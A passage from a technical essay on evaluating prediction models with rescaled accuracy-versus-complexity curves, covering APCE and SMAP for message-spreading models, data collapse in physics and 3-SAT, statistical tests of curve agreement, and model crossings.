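| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 first both times | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 first both times | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | Each first once | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 first | 0 | 0 |
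| 2 and 4 | 1 | 2 first | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 3 first | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | | | 2 |

The APCE is therefore 2/9, or about 0.22. The paper uses N both for the 9 in this calculation and for the size of the network in a later formula. From here on, N means only the size of the network.

The last three rows of the table show a weakness of PCE. A pair that appears together only once always has a PCE of 0, because a single observation can't be inconsistent. If two users' order is purely random, their PCE averages 0.5 with two joint appearances, 0.69 with three and 0.92 with ten. A small collection of sequences can therefore look more orderly than a large one produced by the same process.

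APCE and MAP also measure different things. Suppose the same user starts every message, and nine others, chosen at random each time, share it in alphabetical order. APCE is 0, but no model can do better than chance at predicting which nine users will share the message. If every message instead reaches the same ten users in random order, APCE is close to 1, but predicting the users is trivial.

Neither case is realistic. On a real or simulated network, a message tends to reach users near its source sooner and more often, so when the order is consistent, the set of users is usually predictable too. This link comes from how messages spread, so an evaluator using APCE on another kind of sequence should check that it holds there.

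### Synthetic and real datasets

Xie and colleagues generated 2,640 synthetic datasets on networks of 100 to 1,000 users, with an average of 3 to 10 links per user. Some were random networks, in which every pair of users has the same chance of a link. Others were scale-free networks, in which a few users have a very large number of links. Three processes spread the messages:

- In the independent cascade process, each user who shares a message gets one chance to pass it to each neighbour.
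- In the linear threshold process, users share a message once enough of their neighbours have done so.
- In the susceptible-infectious process, the message spreads like a disease from which nobody recovers.

Each sequence contained at least 10 users and at most a tenth of the network, so sequences in a network of 500 users contained 10 to 50 users.

They also drew 900 datasets from three real platforms. One is Douban, a Chinese social network, whose data cover the 100 most popular users and their followers.

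| Platform | Users | Links | Original sequences | Length of sequences in the test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 137,093 | 3,589,811 | 569 | 10 to 40 |
| Digg | 279,632 | 2,617,993 | 3,553 | 10 to 100 |
| Douban | 13,777 | 567,250 | 21,756 | 10 to 40 |

To vary the complexity of the real data, they selected a fixed number of users from each original sequence and kept them in the same order.

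### From scattered points to one curve

For CDK on random networks with the independent cascade process, MAP tended to fall as APCE rose, but datasets with nearly the same APCE could have very different MAP scores.

Xie and colleagues attributed the scatter to two settings. A larger network lowers MAP because the model has more candidates to choose from, while a longer sequence raises MAP because more of those candidates are correct. They therefore defined scaled mean average precision, or SMAP:

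SMAP = MAP × N/L

When they plotted SMAP against APCE, the points for different network sizes and sequence lengths came together on one curve. The other two spreading processes gave almost the same curve. Xie and colleagues fitted the combined points with an exponential decay:

SMAP = y₀ + A × e^(−B × APCE)

Here y₀ is the level the curve flattens towards, A is its height above that level when APCE is 0, and B sets how quickly it falls. If B were 5, every increase of 0.14 in APCE would halve the remaining height above y₀.

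The fit had an R² of 0.94, which is close for so many different settings. Points still typically lie about a quarter of the overall standard deviation of SMAP from the curve (√(1 − 0.94) ≈ 0.24). Two models related to CDK also gave exponential curves, each with an R² of 0.97.

Part of the fall in SMAP could come from the weakness in APCE. In a network of fixed size, longer sequences make pairs of users appear together more often, which raises the measured APCE. Longer sequences also make N/L smaller, which lowers SMAP unless MAP rises in proportion. Together, these effects could produce a falling curve even if disorder had no influence on the model. They can't be the whole explanation here, because MAP already tended to fall before the rescaling. An evaluator can check for the problem by plotting only datasets with the same N and L, since N/L is then constant and can't create a trend.

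### Why block entropy did not work

The usual measure of disorder in a sequence is block entropy. It slides a window of n elements along the data, counts how often each block of n appears, and calculates

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the share of blocks that are equal to x. Block entropy works well for DNA, which has only four bases, so that short blocks recur constantly. In a message-spreading sequence, every user appears at most once and the network has hundreds or thousands of users, so blocks rarely recur.

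If no block recurs, block entropy depends only on the number of blocks. For example, 100 sequences of 20 users contain 1,700 blocks of four. If all of them are different, the entropy is log₂ 1,700, or 10.7 bits, no matter how regular the order of the users is.

Block entropy also misses regularities between users who aren't next to each other. A comes before D in both ABD and ACD, but the order is inconsistent in ABD and DCA. Each pair of sequences contains four different blocks of two, so each has a block entropy of 2 bits. APCE is 0 for the first pair and 1/3 for the second.

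Xie and colleagues also tested block entropy on their synthetic data, again with CDK and SMAP. With blocks of two, SMAP fell as entropy rose, much as it does with APCE, but the points did not fall on an exponential curve. With longer blocks, the entropy took only a few distinct values, as expected from the calculation above, and no function fitted well. The fit therefore depended on the choice of complexity measure as well as the factor N/L.

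### SMAP as a multiple of chance

Xie and colleagues justify the factor N/L by the direction of each effect. The definitions suggest a more specific reason, though this is an inference, not an experimental result. If a model ranks all N users at random and L of them are correct, about L/N of the users in any long stretch from the top of the ranking will be correct. Its MAP is therefore roughly L/N, and multiplying by N/L gives a SMAP of roughly 1. A model with a SMAP of 4 has about four times the MAP of a random ranking.

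This interpretation might also explain why the points merge. Suppose a model can rule out three-quarters of the users and ranks the rest at random. The correct users then make up 4L/N of the remaining pool, so SMAP is about 4 for any network size and sequence length. If the disorder of the data determines what share of the network a model can rule out, datasets with equal APCE will have similar SMAP.

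The chance level is only approximately L/N. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, showed that the common assumption of an exact match is wrong, and that the error is largest for small collections. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, give an exact formula. For a random ranking of the whole network, multiplying their result by N/L gives

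chance SMAP = 1 + (N − L)(H − 1) / (L(N − 1))

where H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. The excess over 1 is roughly (H − 1)/L, so it is largest for short sequences. The table applies the formula to three settings within the range of the synthetic data. The last column shows the chance level if the evaluator scores only the top L names and gives no credit for correct users further down.

| Network size N | Sequence length L | N/L | Chance SMAP, all users ranked | Chance SMAP, only top L scored |
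|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 1.38 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.06 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1.64 | 0.30 |

When all users are ranked, a SMAP of 1.6 is chance level in one setting and more than 50% above chance in another. This difference could create scatter unrelated to the model near the hard end of the curve, where a model barely beats guessing. Dividing MAP by the exact chance score instead of by L/N would remove that scatter.

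The formula for AP requires a rank for every correct user, which implies a ranking of the whole network. But many studies score a shorter list, and its length can greatly change MAP. Xie and colleagues reproduce earlier results in which the Embedded-IC model has a MAP of 0.75% on Twitter with a predicted list of 100 users and 43% with a list of 900. The factor N/L does not include the length of the predicted list, so results can fall on one curve only if the evaluator sets that length by the same rule in every setting.

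### Why the points must separate at the easy end

The method is also limited because MAP can't be higher than 1, so SMAP can't be higher than N/L. In the synthetic data, N/L ranges from 10 to 100. Perfect predictions therefore score 10 on some datasets and 100 on others, and no single curve can pass through both values at the same APCE.

The next table shows the MAP that a model needs for a given SMAP on two datasets from a network of 1,000 users.

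| SMAP | MAP needed when L = 100 | MAP needed when L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 20 | Impossible | 0.20 |
| 100 | Impossible | 1.00 |

A model with L = 100 can get better at ruling out users only until it has eliminated 90% of the network, while one with L = 10 can improve until it has eliminated 99%. If the data become regular enough, SMAP therefore levels off at 10 on the dataset with long sequences but keeps rising on the one with short sequences.

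The two datasets can share a curve only while it stays below 10. Their curves will probably begin to separate before that, because a MAP of 0.8 leaves much less room for improvement than a MAP of 0.08. Many practical results are far from this limit. In the 2021 tests on Twitter, Digg and Douban, for example, CDK's highest MAP was 0.182. The problem is most likely to arise with very regular data, which is also where CDK overtakes the more elaborate related models in Xie and colleagues' comparison.

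One possible remedy is to rescale the odds instead of the score, by multiplying MAP/(1 − MAP) by (N − L)/L. The result is close to SMAP when MAP and L/N are both small. For a SMAP of 2, the rescaled odds are 2.25 with L = 100 and 2.02 with L = 10. Perfect predictions have infinite odds on every dataset, so the ceilings no longer differ. But for a SMAP of 8, the rescaled odds are 36 with L = 100 and 8.6 with L = 10, so points that coincide under one scaling separate under the other. Data from the easy end are needed to show which scaling, if either, keeps the points together.

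### What did not merge

The curve still depended on the shape of the network after the rescaling. On scale-free networks, the three spreading processes again gave one exponential curve for CDK, but it differed from the curve for random networks. The lowest APCE on scale-free networks was above 0.3, compared with about 0.1 on random networks, so the scale-free data don't cover very regular sequences.

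Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference. One likely cause is that L/N doesn't account for some users being easier to reach than others. In a scale-free network, most messages probably pass through the few users with many links. Suppose sequences in a network of 1,000 users are 50 users long, and the 50 best-connected users each appear in half of the sequences. A model that always ranks those 50 users first would have a MAP of at least about 0.25 and a SMAP of at least 5, without using any information about who started the message. An evaluator could divide MAP by the score of this simple strategy instead of by L/N, although that might not bring the two curves together.

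Results from real platforms were noisier than synthetic ones, and accuracy differed across platforms, so Xie and colleagues drew a separate curve for each platform. APCE values on Twitter and Douban ran only from about 0.1 to 0.5, the middle of the range seen on Digg. Xie and colleagues link this narrow range to the short sequences in those two datasets. The pairs problem may add to the noise on Twitter, because with 569 sequences, most pairs of users have few chances to appear together.

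For the real data, the researchers also had to choose what N means. A message on Twitter involves a tiny part of the network, so they set N to the number of users in the part where the messages spread. With the full network of 137,093 users and sequences of 10, N/L would be about 13,700. Using the smaller number is reasonable, but the height of the curve then depends on how they draw the boundary of that part, and SMAP values from a study that draws it differently aren't directly comparable with theirs.

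The results support a single curve for each model and type of network across a range of sizes, lengths and spreading processes, but not one curve for a model on all data.

### The authors' limits and later work

Xie and colleagues list the amount of computation among the method's drawbacks. A curve needs many rounds of training and testing instead of the one needed for a single score. For the most elaborate of the three related models, the 2021 paper reports running times of 40 minutes on Digg and 168 minutes on Twitter. At 40 minutes each, 900 datasets would take 25 days on one machine, though the shortened sequences should run faster.

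They also warn that the pattern holds only in the range of settings that prediction studies usually consider, and that accuracy and disorder may be related differently in extreme cases. They leave finding the boundaries of that range to future work, though the ceiling at N/L is one of them.

Their third concern is whether the method would work in other fields. In this task, the disorder of the sequences is nearly the same as the difficulty of predicting them, and a researcher can raise or lower it. Images and ordinary text have no comparably simple quantity to measure and adjust. Each new task would also need its own version of N/L. For a multiple-choice test, the chance level is one divided by the number of options, but a program or an essay has no obvious chance level to divide by.

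No later study appears to have reused APCE or SMAP, but researchers in neighbouring fields have worked on related problems. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025) tests whether models that forecast a message's popularity keep their ranking under stricter evaluation rules. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) tried to merge learning curves from 18 datasets. A power law fitted most of the individual curves well, but the curves merged only partly.

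The closest later work is *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems* (Xu, Ding and Li, 2026), which studies predictions of the next item a user will choose. It estimates the entropy of that choice and converts it into an effective number of candidates. An entropy of 3 bits, for example, is equivalent to a choice among 8 (2³) equally likely items. The most likely item then has a probability of at least 1/8, so the best possible predictor is right at least that often.

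Xu and colleagues left the number of candidates out of their estimate because that number has no agreed definition. It could be the size of the whole catalogue, a retrieved shortlist, or a test sample. The same objection applies to the N in SMAP. Their estimate ranked the difficulty of real datasets in nearly the same order as the best accuracy reached by existing models, with a rank correlation of up to 0.914. It describes the data rather than any particular model, so it could replace APCE on the horizontal axis, but it does not provide a curve by itself.

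## Testing whether a single curve is real

Points from different settings can seem to share one curve when they don't. Engineers and physicists used data collapse long before anyone applied it to machine learning, and their experience shows when to trust it.

### Where data collapse comes from

A pump produces less pressure as more liquid flows through it. Engineers plot this as a curve, which changes if they run the pump faster or build the same design in a larger size. The curves merge into one when engineers plot gH/(n²D²) against Q/(nD³), where Q is the flow, H is the height to which the pump can lift the liquid (a measure of pressure), n is the rotation speed, D is the diameter of the rotating part, and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

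Suppose a pump running at 1,000 revolutions per minute lifts 100 litres per second to a height of 20 metres. At 1,500 revolutions per minute, it should lift 150 litres per second to 45 metres. A version with twice the diameter, running at the original speed, should lift 800 litres per second to 80 metres. All three results fall on the same point on the rescaled graph.

Engineers can derive these two quantities before they test any pump. If the liquid's viscosity has little effect, these are the natural combinations in which all the units cancel. No exponents are left to adjust, so measured curves that merge are strong evidence for the theory. A pump of a different shape still needs its own curve.

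Physicists often know the form of the rescaling but not its exponents. Bhattacharjee and Seno, in *A Measure of data-collapse for scaling*, define scaling for a quantity m that depends on a variable t and on the size L of the system:

m(t, L) = L^d × f(t / L^c)

If this holds, plotting m/L^d against t/L^c gives the same curve f for every size. When L is the size of a finite system, physicists call this finite-size scaling. They usually have to estimate d and c from the data, often by choosing the values that bring the curves closest together.

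Machine-learning evaluators have even less to guide the rescaling, because accuracy and task length have no physical units that would fix it, and they rarely have a theory that gives its form.

### A good collapse with the wrong exponent

The example closest to computing is the logic problem 3-SAT. A formula consists of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the solver must find variable values that satisfy every clause. Random formulas with few clauses per variable almost always have a solution, and those with many almost never do. The change happens at about 4.2 clauses per variable and gets sharper as the number of variables grows. Formulas near this ratio are also the hardest for search algorithms.

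Kirkpatrick and Selman applied finite-size scaling to this change in their 1994 paper *Critical behavior in the satisfiability of random Boolean expressions*. Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues, in *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction*, describe the experiments. They generated 10,000 random formulas for each data point, with up to 100 variables, and plotted the share without a solution against

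y = N^(1/ν) × (α − α_c) / α_c

Here N is the number of variables and α is the number of clauses per variable. α_c was set to the value of α where the curves for large N crossed, and ν was then chosen to make the slopes match. With α_c at 4.17 and ν at 1.5, the curves merged. *Critical behavior in the computational cost of satisfiability testing* later showed that the median amount of computation needed to solve a formula also followed one curve after rescaling.

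Neither fitted number holds for very large formulas. *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT* (Wilson) proved that ν must be at least 2 if it is well defined. The threshold α_c also seems to be higher than 4.17. *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT* (Lundow, 2017) puts it at no more than 4.262, subject to an unproved assumption, and cites other estimates of 4.258 and 4.267. These values are about 0.09 above the original, which had a stated error of 0.03. Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledged that their error bars were subjective.

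The simpler 2-SAT problem, which has two conditions per clause, gave a similar result, with a fitted ν of 2.6 ± 0.2. *The Scaling Window of the 2-SAT Transition* later proved that the true value is 3.

An error in the exponent ν matters most for extrapolation. Going from 100 variables to a million narrows the transition by a factor of 464 if ν is 1.5, but only 100 if ν is 2.

The fitted curve may still describe the formulas in the experiment well. Wilson's proof sets a minimum width for the transition, but at 100 variables this minimum is about 0.005 of a clause, far too small to conflict with any measurement. The error couldn't show up in the data because they covered too narrow a range of sizes.

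The same problem affects the ratio at which half the formulas have no solution. Kirkpatrick and colleagues obtained 4.17 + 3.1/N^(2/3), while Crawford and Auton had fitted 4.24 + 6/N.

| Variables | Kirkpatrick and colleagues | Crawford and Auton |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.84 | 4.84 |
| 100 | 4.31 | 4.30 |
| 1,000 | 4.20 | 4.25 |
| No limit | 4.17 | 4.24 |

The formulas agree closely between 10 and 100 variables, so only larger problems could show which one is better.

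### Measuring the distance between curves

Bhattacharjee and Seno wanted to measure how well datasets collapse onto a single curve instead of judging it by eye. Their method rescales all the datasets, takes one as a reference, and interpolates between its points. It then measures how far the other datasets' points lie from that reference curve, using only the range where they overlap. It repeats this with each dataset as the reference and averages the distances. The average is zero for a perfect collapse, and a computer can search for the exponents that make it smallest.

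The method was tested on two physical models with known exponents, using exact data for systems of 10 to 90 units. It worked well for the first model. For the second, it estimated c as −0.945 ± 0.02, although the true value is −1. The data contained no noise, so the gap arose because small systems don't follow the scaling law exactly. The error bar was based on the sharpness of the minimum and did not account for this.

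The average distance also depends on the units of the rescaled axis. If d is very large, dividing by L^d makes every value nearly zero, and the distance between the curves becomes tiny even though their shapes differ.

A measure by Houdayer and Hartmann avoids this by comparing the distance with sampling error. *Critical quench dynamics of Wegner's $\mathbb{Z}_2$ gauge model* (2026) gives it as

S = (1/n) × Σ (y − Y)² / (s_y² + s_Y²)

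Here n is the number of points, y is a measured value, Y is the value the other datasets predict at the same place, and s_y and s_Y are their standard errors. S should be about 1 if the datasets differ only by chance. With 100 independent points, chance would move it by roughly 0.14 either way, so a value of 2 would be clear evidence of a real difference.

*Localization renormalization and quantum Hall systems* (2023) describes the published measures of collapse quality as qualitatively equivalent because they all estimate the distance between rescaled datasets. That is reasonable for finding the best exponents, but deciding whether the best collapse is good enough requires a measure that includes sampling error.

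If the rescaling changes only the horizontal axis, the evaluator can measure the horizontal distance between the curves instead, as *A violation of universality in anomalous Fourier's law* (2015) does. For a performance-complexity curve, this gives an easily understood result, such as "tasks in setting B behave as if they were 15% longer". This method doesn't work where the curves are flat, because a small change in accuracy there corresponds to a large change in complexity.

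### Why a high R² is not enough

R² compares the scatter around a fitted curve with the total variation in the data. If accuracy falls a long way from the easy end to the hard end, the total variation is large, so R² can be high even when the settings clearly differ.

| Rescaled complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in setting A | 95% | 75% | 55% | 35% | 15% |
| Accuracy in setting B | 85% | 65% | 45% | 25% | 5% |

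Setting A scores 10 points higher than the other setting at every complexity level, but a single line midway between them has an R² of 0.97. Without the easiest and hardest levels, R² drops to 0.91, although the gap between the settings is the same.

S is a better test if there are enough data. If each accuracy comes from 400 tasks, S is about 15, so the settings almost certainly follow different curves. If each comes from only 20 tasks, S is about 0.7, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. A low S from a small experiment doesn't show that the curves are the same.

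Xie and colleagues report R² values of 0.94 to 0.97 and no other measure of fit. These values show that disorder and the rescaled score are closely related, but networks of 200 and 1,000 users could still follow different curves.

### A test procedure

The following steps make it harder to mistake a flexible rescaling for a real pattern.

1. Write down the rescaling before plotting the results, including any exponents that theory or separate measurements can supply.
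2. Count the numbers left to adjust. If each setting has its own adjustable stretch and its own adjustable power, almost any two smoothly falling curves can be made to look alike.
3. Calculate S, and plot each setting's distance from the shared curve separately. If one setting is always above the curve and another always below, they don't share it.
4. Leave out whole settings, preferably the largest, then predict their results from the rest. Leaving out random points is a weaker test, because other points from the same setting remain in the fit.

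Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, come close to the ideal in the first step. They studied how a language model's error at predicting the next token falls with more training data, when the model can see only the previous n tokens. Their theory gives the rescaling

error = n^(−γ) × f(P / n^(2β))

where P is the number of training tokens. The exponent β describes how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance, and they measured it directly from the text. The learning curves for different values of n then merged approximately, with no further adjustment.

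The other exponent, γ, describes how much easier the next token is to predict with more context. It is less independent of the learning curves, because its estimate comes from the errors of the models with the most training data, which are also the curves' end points. Part of the vertical agreement between the curves therefore follows from how γ was estimated. A stricter test would estimate γ from one family of models and use it to rescale the curves of another. The estimates of γ were similar across three kinds of model, which suggests that this would work.

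In the second step, the evaluator also has to check that each adjustable number can be estimated separately from the data. *Avalanche Spatial Structure and Multivariable Scaling Functions* (2011) describes a case where large changes in two exponents mostly cancel and produce similar collapses. The same could happen with social networks if every sequence contained exactly a tenth of the users, because an evaluator could not tell whether accuracy depended on network size, sequence length or both. The datasets need sequences of different lengths on networks of the same size.

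The choice of vertical axis also affects how convincing a collapse looks. *SOC computer simulations* (2013) points out that a collapse isn't unique, because multiplying all the rescaled values by any function of the horizontal position gives another one. Some of these collapses spread the data over many more orders of magnitude, which makes differences between the curves harder to see. Evaluators should therefore inspect both the curve and how far the data fall from it.

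### When the same variable affects both axes

Two ratios can be correlated just because they share a denominator. Karl Pearson described this in 1897 and called it spurious correlation. If three quantities are independent and vary by the same small percentage, dividing the first two by the third gives ratios with a correlation of about 0.5.

The plots of SMAP (rescaled accuracy) against APCE (disorder) could have a similar problem, because network size N and sequence length L affect SMAP directly and also affect APCE by changing the number of times that pairs of users appear together.

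The next table shows how large this effect can be for 1,000 sequences, each with L users chosen at random from a network of 1,000 and placed in random order. The data are therefore equally disordered in every row. The last two columns give the SMAP of a model that ranks all users at random and of a model whose MAP is always 0.2.

| L | N/L | Average joint appearances per pair | Expected APCE | SMAP, random ranking | SMAP, MAP always 0.2 |
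|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 2 |
| 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 0.65 | 1.12 | 4 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 1.32 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 1.64 | 20 |

In both cases SMAP falls as APCE rises, even though disorder does not affect the model. For the model with constant MAP, an exponential curve fits the four points with an R² of 0.97 (calculated on the logarithm of SMAP). An evaluator who saw only that plot might conclude that disorder reduces the model's performance.

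The effect is probably smaller in Xie and colleagues' data because messages tend to reach users near their source, so many pairs appear together more often than in this example. More sequences also reduce the effect. With 100,000, the expected APCE would be above 0.9 in every row.

Disorder matters in their data, since MAP tended to fall even before the rescaling. It is unclear how much the shared variables affect both the shape of the rescaled curve and how closely the points follow it.

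Shuffling the order of users within each sequence and recalculating APCE would help to answer this. If the shuffled value is far below 1, users appear together too few times in the dataset for APCE to measure disorder properly. Dividing the original APCE by the shuffled value would remove much of the bias.

The decisive check is to fit a separate curve to each combination of network size and sequence length, using this corrected measure. If these curves all fall and coincide, the single pooled curve is real. If they are flat, or fall but sit at different heights, the pooled curve is at least partly an artefact.

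### When curves can and cannot merge

In the formula that Raju and Netrapalli propose for accuracy on long repetitive tasks, accuracy depends on the length c only through rc², and a second parameter, q, sets how sharply accuracy drops. Two models with the same q therefore have the same curve when accuracy is plotted against c × √r, but no change of r can make their curves match if q differs.

The table uses their fitted values for two of their tasks, the Tower of Hanoi and the chain of multiplications and additions.

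| Task and model | q | Accuracy at c√r = 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.5 | At 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, DeepSeek-R1 | 3.4 | 99% | 60% | 25% | 12% |
| Hanoi, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2 | 99% | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| Hanoi, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 | 99% | 61% | 28% | 14% |
| Chain, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.9 | 100% | 55% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Chain, DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8 | 99% | 61% | 29% | 15% |
| Chain, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.01 | 95% | 68% | 49% | 38% |

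The three Hanoi curves nearly coincide. By these fits, 100 moves are as hard for Pro as about 54 are for Flash and 29 for DeepSeek-R1, so one conversion factor per model accounts for almost all the difference between them. On the chain task, the models' curves have different shapes. At twice the length where rc² equals 1, Pro still succeeds 38% of the time, while Flash almost never does.

Even the Hanoi curves may not be identical. The values of q have standard errors of about 0.1, so the difference between 3.0 and 3.4 is nearly three times its own standard error. But this difference changes accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, which is hard to detect with the usual 200 attempts at each length, so one curve is accurate enough for most purposes.

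The table shows what the formula implies but doesn't test it. Raju and Netrapalli estimated r and q from the same results the curves describe. For an independent test, an evaluator could estimate r for each model from short tasks, assume one value of q for all three, and predict accuracy on longer tasks.

### Normalising complexity in BeyondBench

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, tried to put very different tasks on comparable scales. Their benchmark generates new problems for 44 tasks, and they used it to test 101 language models. They normalised complexity with a different formula for each kind of task:

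| Task | Normalised complexity |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Base-2 logarithm of the number of moves |
| Sudoku | Number of empty cells |
| Graph colouring | Number of points × density of connections |
| Arithmetic on lists | Length of list × base-10 logarithm of the largest value |

After this step, accuracy still fell roughly in a straight line on arithmetic and sorting, but on Sudoku and the N-Queens puzzle (placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another) it stayed fairly stable and then dropped sharply. Changing the units of the horizontal axis can't turn one shape into the other, so the tasks don't share a curve.

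The normalisation is also weak. The "normalised" complexity of the Tower of Hanoi is just the number of disks. The other formulas count cells, connections and digits, and there is no basis for treating ten of one as equivalent to ten of another.

Srivastava and colleagues also propose that the sharp drops happen at about 0.7 × log₂(context length) reasoning steps. That gives 10.5 steps for a context length (the amount of text a model can process at once) of 32,768 tokens and 11.9 for one four times as long. These can't be ordinary solution steps, because a five-disk Tower of Hanoi already takes 31 moves and most open-source models did well on puzzles of three to five disks. If the formula uses normalised units instead, the threshold means something different for each task.

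Some of the evidence for sharp drops comes from widely separated problem sizes. For example, models solved 80% to 90% of 4×4 Sudoku grids but fewer than 10% of 9×9 grids. These results show a large decline, but accuracy could have fallen gradually at sizes in between.

Other tasks failed a more basic check, which is that accuracy should fall as complexity rises. On puzzles in which letters stand for digits, one model's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that longer puzzles may give the solver more useful constraints. Word length is therefore a poor measure of complexity for these puzzles, and rescaling it wouldn't help.

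### Whether equal complexity means equal difficulty

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of people on the same test. A mathematics question about baseball may be easier for pupils who know the game than for equally able pupils who don't. To detect this effect, called differential item functioning, psychologists match people from the two groups by total score and compare how often each group answers the question correctly.

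An evaluator can use the same method to test a data collapse, with settings in place of groups and rescaled complexity in place of total score. In the earlier example, setting A was 10 points ahead of setting B at every level. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard way of combining matched comparisons, gives a single odds ratio of 1.8, meaning that the odds of success are 1.8 times as high in setting A as in setting B at the same rescaled complexity. If the two settings shared a curve, the ratio would be close to 1.

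A single ratio can miss curves that cross, because an advantage on easy tasks may cancel a disadvantage on hard ones. Logistic regression can test for both kinds of difference:

ln(odds of success) = b₀ + b₁x + b₂g + b₃xg

Here x is the logarithm of complexity, and g is 0 for one setting and 1 for the other. If b₂ is nonzero but b₃ is zero, one curve is a shifted copy of the other, and multiplying complexity by a constant in one setting makes them coincide. If b₃ is nonzero, the slopes differ and no constant will make the curves coincide. The first case corresponds to a difference in r in Raju and Netrapalli's formula, and the second to a difference in q.

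The method can also show whether a type of task is equally hard for different families of models. Suppose models from two families each solve 60% of a benchmark, but those from one family solve 70% of the geometry problems and those from the other only 40%. The geometry problems then have no single level of difficulty for both families. The evaluator should draw separate curves for the geometry problems, or leave them out of the comparison and report their scores separately.

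Matching works only if the matching variable is fair. If many questions favour one group, the total score favours it too, and the comparison hides some of the bias. Psychologists reduce this problem by removing the suspect questions and recalculating the scores. An evaluator who chose the rescaling to bring the settings onto one curve has a similar problem, because the matched values are calculated on the assumption that the settings agree. The evaluator then has to make the comparison with settings that were not used to choose the rescaling.

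## Comparing models and predicting results from their curves

Plotting two models' curves on the same axis shows which model does better at each level of complexity and where the lead changes. If the curves cross beyond the measured points, the position of the crossing depends on the formula chosen for the curves, and the data can't confirm it.

### Three related models of message spreading

Xie and colleagues first compared three models. CDK, the model from the rescaling experiments, gives each user one position in an abstract space. A variant, PAE (position-aware asymmetric embedding), gives each user two positions, one for influencing others and one for being influenced. IAE (independent asymmetric embedding) uses many separate spaces for the second kind of position, so that learning from one message interferes less with learning from another. They expected IAE to rank first, PAE second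 and CDK last, because extra spaces should improve predictions and earlier experiments had produced that order.

The curves gave the same ranking on disordered data, which has a high APCE. But on the most regular data from random networks, CDK had the highest rescaled accuracy (SMAP). Xie and colleagues suggest that such an easy task doesn't need the extra spaces, but did not test this.

The expected ranking is not fully independent evidence, because three of the four researchers had created IAE and published the earlier comparison. They had no similar reason to expect CDK to win. The crossing behind that result also falls within the range of the data, and it partly recurs in other settings.

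| Data | Lowest APCE | CDK on the most regular data |
|---|---|---|
| Random networks | About 0.1 | Above PAE and IAE |
| Scale-free networks | Above 0.3 | Above PAE, below IAE |
| Digg | Below 0.1 | Above PAE, close to IAE |
| Twitter and Douban | About 0.1 | No crossing |

Xie and colleagues attribute the missing crossings on Twitter and Douban to a lack of very regular data, but that may not be the whole reason. CDK overtook PAE on scale-free networks at an APCE above 0.3, and the Twitter and Douban data extend well below that. The crossing point therefore seems to depend on the network as well as on APCE.

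An evaluator can check this kind of crossing without relying on the rescaling by counting how often CDK wins in each range of APCE. The models ran on the same datasets, so the factor N/L multiplies their scores equally and can't change which one scores higher on a given dataset.

### Eight newer models and a predicted crossing

Xie and colleagues then drew curves for eight models published between 2016 and 2023. Two of the newest, RotDiff and STAHGCN, were generally the best. STAHGCN led on easier data, but RotDiff's accuracy fell more slowly as the data became more disordered. The researchers predict from the fitted curves that RotDiff would overtake STAHGCN on very difficult tasks.

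This second crossing is an extrapolation, and small errors in the fit can move it a long way. Suppose one model's SMAP follows 12 × e^(−2.5 × APCE) and another's follows 10 × e^(−B × APCE). The curves cross at

APCE = ln(12/10) / (2.5 − B)

The curves cross at an APCE of 0.61 if B is 2.2 and at 0.91 if B is 2.3. If B is 2.35, the formula gives 1.22, which is impossible because APCE can't exceed 1. Raising this one fitted number by 7% therefore changes whether RotDiff is predicted to overtake STAHGCN at all. Even if it does, both models may be so close to chance by then that the lead has little practical value.

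Conventional scores did not give a clear ranking either. Xie and colleagues compared the two models by MAP and by HITS, the share of the first k predicted users who are among the first k actual ones. The two scores, three platforms and five lengths of predicted list gave 30 comparisons, of which STAHGCN won 18 and RotDiff won 12. For an older pair, Topo-LSTM beat Embedded-IC by 17 to 13. Xie and colleagues point out that a researcher could choose data or settings to make either model in a pair look better.

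But the results for the newer pair are not just noise, because the winner depends on the length of the list.

| Length of predicted list | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by RotDiff | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparisons won by STAHGCN | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who needs only the ten most likely recipients might reasonably choose RotDiff on any platform. The curves of SMAP against APCE don't show this because neither axis represents list length.

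The curves can still help in choosing between models that perform similarly. Topo-LSTM performed better than Embedded-IC in most conditions, but the two were hard to tell apart on regular data, where Xie and colleagues recommend Embedded-IC because it needs less computation.

Two of the eight models, DyDiff-VAE and MIDPMS, were at a disadvantage because they normally use the content of messages, which this task leaves out. The researchers gave them random numbers instead, and both did worse than an older model, DCE, over a wide range of APCE. Their curves are weak evidence of how they would perform with the content available.

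### Crossings among language models

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on logic problems in nine bins of increasing complexity. Each problem has three possible answers, so guessing gives 33%. The table shows four of their 16 models.

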